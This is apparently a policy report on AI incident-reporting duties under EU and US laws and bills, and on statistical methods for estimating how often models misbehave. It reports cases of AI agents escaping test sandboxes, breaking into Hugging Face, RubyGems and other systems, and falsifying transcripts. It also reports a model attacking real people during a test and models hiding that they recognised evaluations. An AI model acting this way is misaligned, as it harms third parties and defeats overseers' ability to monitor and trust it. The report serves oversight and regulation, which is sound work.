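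The OECD's definition of an AI incident has a similar heading for critical infrastructure, yet OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the breach as an incident because it disrupted infrastructure. An AI system generated that entry, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. The entry still shows that counts based on similar wording could easily differ.

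The Commission has tried to fix the problem through interpretation. Its guidelines for model providers add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission enforces the rules on models and has said it will follow its guidelines.

It is less clear that "related to the model" covers attacks by a model, because the phrase could refer only to attacks on one, such as a theft of its weights. LawAI points out that the guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, meaning that a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the model can be the attacker. But the security breached in that example is still the security around the model. The Code provides better support, because it requires a report if a model's involvement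 led "directly or indirectly" to a serious cybersecurity breach, regardless of the target.

The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure before the company stopped them. If those computers count as the model's "physical infrastructure", the breach fits even the narrower reading, and OpenAI would have had an incident to report even if the agents had never breached Hugging Face.

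Neither the guidelines nor the Code explains how bad a breach must be to count as serious. LawAI thinks this one qualifies because of the number of agents, the falsified transcripts, and the agents' defeat of barriers meant to separate them from the internet and from one another. These reasons all concern the models' behaviour, and a regulator who judged seriousness by the damage to the victim might reach a different conclusion.

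### Unreleased models

Even a serious breach may fall outside the Act if the model responsible was never on the market, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of unreleased models. According to MLex (2026), the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear whether it still applies when a model leaves a test that was supposed to be contained. The Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that "testing" means something a company does deliberately.

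In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. The Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. But that claim is easier to defend for a model on its way to the market than for one OpenAI never planned to sell. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product enters the market.

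LawAI's solution relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the intrusion at Hugging Face to 11 July. Sol's agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. LawAI argues that if Sol's involvement made the breach reportable, the report had to cover every model that played a significant part, including the internal one, because a report that omitted the main attacker would lack the "relevant information" the Act requires.

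This is a sensible reading, but it makes the duty depend on when OpenAI happened to launch Sol. If OpenAI had postponed the launch by two weeks, the same agents could have done the same things to Hugging Face with no released model involved. A company that tests only internal models would have a stronger argument for silence, even though those models may be its most capable and have the fewest safeguards.

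OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. This does not prove that it had to, since a company may report an event out of caution or because it is already public. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the breach, and Anthropic because one of its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily supplied some documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

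### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

OpenAI did not formally report an incident from two months earlier. On 12 May 2026, the security team at RubyGems, a public library of software packages, announced that it was dealing with a major attack and had paused new registrations. Four months later, independent researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 packages (Constantin, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

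OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about exploiting security flaws. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can pursue a harmless task by harmful means. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, explains that many of the packages were collecting public data from British government websites. Some packages also tried to steal access keys, though it is not clear whether they succeeded.

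S. 2938 would probably cover the incident, because flooding another organisation's library is unlikely to be within the scope OpenAI intended. SB 53 would not cover it on the known facts. Under the EU Act, coverage depends on what counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the agents stole no keys, the incident might be only a near miss, and LawAI notes that the Commission has not clarified whether near misses count.

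Soares says the Act required the missing report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke the story in September, is more cautious and says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. It suggests OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the one incident the company had clearly reported was also the most serious one known.

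Another possibility is that OpenAI did not know about the attack. Willison points out that the company either failed to find it in its own records after the Hugging Face breach or found it and chose not to tell RubyGems. If OpenAI failed to find it, a broader definition of "serious incident" could not fix that failure of detection. But not knowing could not excuse OpenAI's silence after the researchers published their findings. About a week later, the Commission still had no formal report.

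Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived.

Less is known about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. LawAI cites it, along with the RubyGems incident, as an example of the risk of underreporting, and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office. LawAI suggests extending the EU duty to purely internal models if an incident has a substantial impact within the EU. A breach in Australia might still fall outside that extended duty, even though the same model could attack a European hospital a week later.

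### Facts that only an investigation can supply

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot identify deception without investigating, and the same objection applies to catastrophic risk. If the duty to report depends on finding either one, it begins only after an investigation, even though the report might be what starts an investigation.

On 21 July, outsiders did not know how secure the sandbox in the Hugging Face breach had been, what instructions the models had received, or how hard it had been to stop them. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days later, on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an independent investigation the same day. A lawyer advising OpenAI in July could honestly have concluded that there was too little evidence of deception to require a report, but might have advised differently after learning about the transcripts.

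The "reasonable belief" standard in Illinois and New York helps more when a company is unsure what happened than when it knows what happened but cannot tell whether the incident amounts to a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The broader triggers that Arnold and Llerena propose would let a developer report an event without first settling those questions. If a full report would get in the way of stopping an attack, the developer could send a short notice first and the details later. LawAI favours triggers that staff can observe directly, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model. OpenAI could have applied that test on 20 July, when it identified a link between its agents and the intrusion.

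The main objection to lower reporting triggers is that they would burden companies and might discourage demanding tests. Suppose one developer runs 100 difficult tests a year with safeguards turned off and has to report six incidents, while a competitor runs five easy tests and reports none. The first developer looks more dangerous, although it may know more about its models. If reports bring bad publicity or investigations, that developer has a reason to test less.

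Arnold and Llerena accept that badly designed rules could have this effect. If a duty applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by doing fewer or weaker ones. They suggest minimum requirements, periodic reports for less urgent events, and letting companies combine or anonymise some reports. Each of these has a drawback. For example, an anonymous report would not have told RubyGems whose agents were attacking it.

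The objection is strongest for triggers based on what a model can do, since a developer can avoid discovering a capability by not looking for it. It is weaker for an attack on an outside company. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its models were involved, so OpenAI could not have kept the event secret. A developer can also reduce the number of attacks it has to report by improving its sandboxes, without giving up difficult tests. A duty to report attacks on third parties would therefore discourage testing less than a duty to report every dangerous ability a test reveals.

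### Loss of control, weaponisation, both or neither

Justin Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, called the breach one of the first real cases of a loss-of-control scenario. But OpenAI called it a "warning shot" showing that such incidents are possible, which implies that the breach was not yet one. OpenAI also wrote that future capabilities "could allow for real loss of control".

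The definitions of loss of control divide in the same way. S. 2938 covers the breach because its definition includes going beyond the intended scope. The EU Code probably does too, since OpenAI could not reliably direct agents whose activities it had not noticed. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, as far as anyone knows, extremely costly. OpenAI later paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold, but it had already stopped the breach and did so to prevent another. On the Apollo scale, the breach would be a deviation unless its total cost reached about $1.4 billion.

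The breach was not weaponisation in the sense of a hostile actor using a model to cause harm. Covino and colleagues contrast it with the 2025 espionage campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude. In that campaign, people directed and supervised the attacks, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

Yet a deliberate attack could have had the same effect on the victim. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose, people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and it could lead to indictments or sanctions. Loss of control and weaponisation differ in who wanted the attack to happen, which the victim may be unable to see. Between 16 and 21 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken in but could not have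 said whether it had escaped from a laboratory or a spy was using it.

The breach might still fall under part (B) of S. 2938, because that part covers a risk of weaponisation. Models that can break into a company without human direction would be useful to a hostile state, and OpenAI warns that others may use comparable models for deliberate attacks. The Energy Department would record the breach as both a loss of control and a weaponisation risk if it treated part (B) as a measure of capability, but only as a loss of control if it required an actual hostile user. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control and the narrow meaning of weaponisation, the breach would be neither, so a regulator that collected only those two kinds of incident would have no record of it.

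A reporting form could avoid this by asking what the model did, who directed it (if anyone), and what abilities it showed. Hugging Face could have answered much of the first question on 16 July and left the second blank until OpenAI came forward.

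## What testing can show about the likelihood of an incident

Senate bill S. 2938 would have the Energy Department find out how likely adverse AI incidents are "for a given advanced AI system". To quantify that likelihood, the department would need a defined event, a unit of exposure (such as a task or an hour of use) and a population of situations from which to draw its tests. The bill loosely defines the event but does not specify the other two.

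The unit matters because a low rate can still mean many incidents. If a model misbehaves once in 10 million tasks and people give it a billion tasks a day, it will misbehave about 100 times a day. The population matters because the same model can behave very differently depending on who uses it. It might reveal a password in one in 50 conversations with a skilled attacker, but in one in 50 million with ordinary office workers. Because the bill requires jailbreaking tests, many of the department's figures would describe a model under attack. Those figures help testers find weaknesses but are a poor guide to ordinary use.

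The measured rate of incidents can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of Claude models breaking into other organisations' systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After discovering a fourth case in August, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million is one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because Claude probably couldn't reach the internet in most of the extra transcripts. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed possible signs of internet access.

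### The rule of three

Most tests for severe incidents find none, so the department would often have to interpret a clean result. Suppose testers run n independent tests, each with the same unknown probability p of an incident, and see no incidents. The probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

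(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the incident rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If people used the model a billion times a day, a rate that high would produce 300,000 incidents a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests alone cannot show where below the bound it lies.

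| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Incidents a day at the bound, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

It is impractical to run most serious tests the 3 billion times that the last row requires. If each test were an agent's attempt at a long task and cost one dollar, the total would be $3 billion.

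The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that testers notice every incident. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and the model always acts the same way within a scenario. The department would then have only 100 independent results, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to 3%. If the software that grades the tests catches only half of the incidents, the bound doubles. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its tests, and it describes the rates it found as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

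### Why the bound covers only the situations tested

A test that finds no problems is evidence about the situations the testers sampled, and a small change can put the model in a situation they did not sample. Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

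The researchers then had another model reword the questions without adding any tricks. Llama had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to a question asking for "the best way to spread" xenophobic attitudes. When the question asked for "the leading method to encourage" such views, the estimate rose to 28%. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, so it is not typical. But a tester who had used only the original question could have run a million tests without seeing a harmful answer and learned almost nothing about the risk from the reworded one.

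One remedy is to draw the tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations to see how accurate their forecasts were.

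Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The method did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. But it did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, and a regulator most needs a forecast when rates change that much.

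These forecasts by Williams and colleagues covered ordinary chat and left out business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although agents are the systems most likely to cause the incidents in S. 2938. Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, another model simulated what those files and websites would return. A GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

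The Energy Department could try to obtain recent conversations through its power to request information necessary to the programme. Outside researchers lack this power but can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

Even perfectly realistic tests will miss rare events if too few tests are run. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

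### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Researchers have found two ways to study events too rare to appear in a test. The simpler one starts from the fact that a query that fails to produce a harmful answer may still have come close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close, then project how the worst queries will get worse as their number grows. Their method has four steps:

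1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each query, measure the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer. Testers can sample many answers or, for one specific answer, calculate its probability directly from the model.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
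4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. It means that ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of success, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −9.21 and −6.91, so considering ten times as many queries moves the logarithm a quarter of the way to zero. If this pattern continues, the logarithm is −5.18 for the worst query in 10,000, a 0.56% chance, and −3.89 for the worst in 100,000, about a 2.1% chance. A developer could therefore expect some users to find a query that works about one time in 50, although no query in its own test worked more than about one time in 1,000.

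Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

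The researchers also tried the method on behaviour closer to loss of control. They gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error was only five percentage points. But as they acknowledge, choosing an answer to a question about shutdown is very different from resisting shutdown during a real task.

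The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion daily uses would be a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has verified that the line stays straight that far. Their method also assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones, and they did not study what happens when the queries differ, for example because attackers learn which requests work.

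### Estimating the probability of a rare output

The other approach tries to calculate the tiny probability itself. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that if an event's probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n tests will nearly always contain no instances of it. We then can't tell from the sample whether the probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

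One solution is importance sampling, in which testers make the event more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Testers create an altered version that does so once in ten attempts and collect 1,000 answers from it, of which 100 are harmful. If each harmful answer was 100,000 times as likely from the altered version as from the original, each counts as 1/100,000 of an event. The estimate is 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. With ordinary sampling, testers would need about a million attempts to see one harmful answer.

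Wu and Hilton altered the inputs rather than the model. They used very small models and asked how often random text would lead a model to choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

Another method, activation extrapolation, fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal signals and calculates how often those signals would combine to produce the output. It can do this without an actual example of the output. In tests, importance sampling tended to be more accurate, and both methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

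Several groups extended this work in 2026. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal signals to make it more willing to cause harm. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead, and estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

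An efficient method can still be imprecise. Yang and colleagues repeated their estimates on the smaller of their two models and measured the error that 95% of them stayed within. For events rarer than one in 10 million, this error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. If the true probability was one in a billion, an estimate could easily be one in 100 million. That would still be useful to a regulator who did not know whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion.

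The direction of an estimate's error can matter as much as its size. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) developed a method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps, much as a one-in-a-million chance can be broken into six successive one-in-ten chances. Their method was often the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's activation method did better because it tends to overestimate. The Energy Department might prefer overestimates for catastrophic events, but a developer would reasonably object if the department presented them as its best guess.

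None of these methods is ready to estimate the likelihood of an adverse AI incident. They were tested on small models, and the larger one that Yang and colleagues used has about 2.6 billion weights. The methods also require software that can recognise the event, which is easy when the event is a particular word but hard when it is a vague category such as scheming.

Long tasks create another problem, because importance sampling multiplies together a correction for every token. If the altered model is 1% more likely to produce each token, the combined correction after 1,000 tokens is a factor of about 21,000. An agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens during a task, so a few runs could dominate the estimate.

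S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary demand a model's weights, which the method of Angell and colleagues requires and most outside researchers lack. But that method and the one from Yang and colleagues estimate the risk for one input at a time, so the department would still have to choose which inputs to use and determine how common each is in practice.

### How good the evidence on loss of control is

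A precise measurement is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Uuk and colleagues examined this problem in their review of 19 studies relevant to loss of control. They asked three questions about each study:

- Does it measure the property it claims to measure? A model that recognises a test may have reasoned about its situation, or may have seen the same test in its training data. The researchers call this construct validity.
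- Does it cover the whole property? A study of resistance to shutdown may leave out quieter methods, such as hiding abilities. This is content validity.
- Do the results carry over to real use? This is external validity.

Three of the researchers independently rated each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each question, and the majority decided. Any "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the researchers classed the property as "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on what the study found. If most were "reasonable", they classed it as "highly" plausible or implausible. They then combined the studies of each property.

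| Property | What it means | Assessments | Verdict | Range with stricter or more generous ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
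| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
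| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get a result | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The overall verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", is a grade of the evidence, and should not be read as "unlikely" or as a finding that current models can escape control. The same label also covers very different amounts of evidence. Goal misgeneralisation received it on the basis of a single study, while strategic deception received it on the basis of seven assessments that mostly agreed. The eight verdicts cannot be combined into a probability of loss of control, because there is no validated model of how the properties work together.

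No study scored "reasonable" on external validity. Uuk and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would be to let it try, which no responsible tester would do. Regulators would therefore get that kind of evidence only from an actual incident.

Since the review's mid-2025 cut-off, the Hugging Face breach has provided some evidence from outside the laboratory, although it began as a test. The review's conclusion about situational awareness is now its most outdated. The strongest study it covered found that models failed tests of this ability, but newer models often consider that they might be in a test.

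### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Almost none of those tests therefore showed how the model acts when it does not suspect a test. The figure does not prove that the model can tell a test from real use, because a model that always suspected a test would score at least as high.

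Williams and colleagues studied whether an earlier model, GPT-5.2, could tell tests from real use. A second copy of the model read records of its work and judged which came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every type of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Records from the simulated deployments looked much more like real use, which is another reason to start tests from real conversations.

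Models do not always disclose that they have identified a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. A tester who relied on what Opus 4.6 wrote would have concluded that it rarely recognised evaluations.

Suppose a model completes 10,000 tests without an incident but suspects a test in 96% of them. Suppose also that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use. Only the other 400 tests are then informative, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of incidents in real use at 3/400, or 0.75%. That is 25 times the bound for 10,000 informative tests. With a billion uses a day, the results could not rule out 7.5 million incidents a day. If the model does not reveal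 its suspicions, testers cannot tell which 400 tests to count.

This is a worst case, and the actual effect may be much smaller. Little public information is available about the size of the effect for Mythos 5.2. The LessWrong user cheema, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), notes that Anthropic found signs that evaluation awareness influenced a choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Those signs came from the model's internal activity as well as its words. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

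A model could behave better or worse in a test than it does after release. Apollo Research (2026) describes the usual worry, that a deceptive model will appear harmless during a test and behave differently after release. The opposite happened with Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, which attacked real people during an AISI test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

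Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nobody real was involved. They are right, because a model that mistakes real people for imaginary ones could harm them. Testers could learn more by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and publishing the difference in results.

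### The case for testing anyway

Tests are much better at proving that something can happen than at measuring how rarely it happens. In the July test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The first of those runs was enough to prove that the model could do this.

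The nine runs also give a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. Both figures apply only to that task with those settings, so they do not estimate the chance of a cyberattack when an office worker asks the same model to summarise a report.

Tests can also compare versions of a model. If an old version leaves its sandbox in 40 of 100 test runs and a new one in 4, the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. If a third version leaves in 3 of 100, the difference between 4 and 3 means very little, because testers would need more than 5,000 runs per version to detect a difference that small reliably. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 model to the next, simulations by Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

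Comparing two models' incident rates is often more reliable than measuring one model's rate, because many flaws in a test affect both models equally. If the grader misses half of all incidents, for example, both rates are half what they should be, but their ratio is still correct. The comparison can mislead if a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, as Anthropic's audits suggest Mythos 5.2 may. The new version could then score better without behaving any better in real use.

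Finally, other people can repeat a test. Letting Mythos 5 attack more strangers would have been unethical, but Järviniemi and colleagues could simulate the incident many times. They found similar problems in other companies' models, which a single incident could not have revealed. A developer that changes its training to fix the problem can rerun the same simulations.

Repetition would also let the Energy Department track its own accuracy. It could forecast a rate for each kind of incident before a model's release, as Williams and colleagues did for chat, and check the forecast against real use a year later. S. 2938 requires an annual update to Congress, which could include the results. But the bill does not require developers to report what happens after release, so the department would have to know which records to ask for.

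## Who must report incidents, and what encourages them to

Under S. 2938, developers would provide records of real incidents only when the Energy Department asked for them. The state laws, two of the House bills and the EU AI Act instead require developers to report incidents without being asked. The table compares five of these duties.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act bill | AI Incident Reporting Act bill | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
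|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any frontier developer | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Any frontier developer | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Commerce Secretary | The AI Office |
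| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 7 days; sooner for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
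| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, a short description | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description | As in SB 53, plus anything Commerce adds by regulation | What happened, when the developer found out, suspected actors and causes, failed safeguards, implications for security and safety | Relevant information, on a Commission template |
| What is published | An annual aggregate | An annual state report | No individual reports; an anonymised annual summary goes to Congress and the President from 2028 | Nothing; Commerce informs ten members of Congress | No routine publication |
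| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Every frontier developer must report incidents under SB 53, but only large ones must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The proposed FRONTIER Act would divide the duties in the same way, with summaries due every three months unless the Commerce Department agrees to another schedule. The summaries matter because a developer may never sell its most capable model. But the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that SB 53 covers only the assessments a developer chooses to make.

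The FRONTIER Act bill's 72-hour rule requires a report to the Commerce Department "except as provided" in its 24-hour rule, which requires a report to a law enforcement agency. On a literal reading, a developer that had told law enforcement about a model loose in a hospital's network would not have to tell the Commerce Department. Congress could avoid this by requiring both reports.

Moran's bill allows more time but requires much more information. The developer would have to send further reports as it learned more, whereas updates are optional under SB 53. Mandatory updates suit incidents like the Hugging Face breach, where important facts emerged weeks later. Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any other report.

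The EU AI Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The deadline may be shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach can still spread.

Until Congress passes one of the bills, the federal government is relying on instructions. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, Hoefer reports. A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how companies should make these disclosures. Immediate disclosure is stricter than any deadline in the table, but none of the laws listed there penalises developers for failing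 to meet it. In September the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

### How many reports there have been

By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had published a count of the reports it had received. The nearest thing to an official figure for incidents comes from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. This is not a count of reports filed, and many of the incidents may not have been reportable.

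*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government testers. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. The state's first annual summary could therefore show no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though AI agents broke into several organisations that year.

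### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Suppose two developers each have 40 reportable incidents in a year. One checks all its agents' transcripts and finds 36 of the incidents, while the other checks one transcript in twenty and finds two. The American duties in the table all depend on what the developer knows or believes, so both companies can comply fully even though the more careful one files 18 times as many reports.

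A simple model shows when looking for incidents pays. Let c be the cost to the developer of finding and reporting an incident, including bad publicity and lawsuits. Let q be the chance that the incident comes to light in some other way, and F the penalty if it does. On these costs alone, looking pays only if:

c < q × F

If c is $2 million, q is 10% and F is a single penalty of $1 million, then q × F is only $100,000, and silence is cheaper. But if the penalty were $1 million a day and the incident came to light 60 days after the deadline, F could reach $60 million, making q × F $6 million, which is more than c. However large the daily penalty, F is zero for a developer that neither knew about the incident nor had reason to.

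The model leaves out how developers benefit from looking for incidents. A developer that finds a fault can fix it before a customer or an attacker finds it, and companies already monitor their agents partly for this reason. But those benefits may not cover the cost of searching for incidents that mainly harm other people.

A law can change any of the three quantities. A duty to look for incidents raises F for a company that failed to notice one. Reports from whistleblowers and victims raise q, and legal protection for those who report lowers c.

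### A duty to look, and to keep the records

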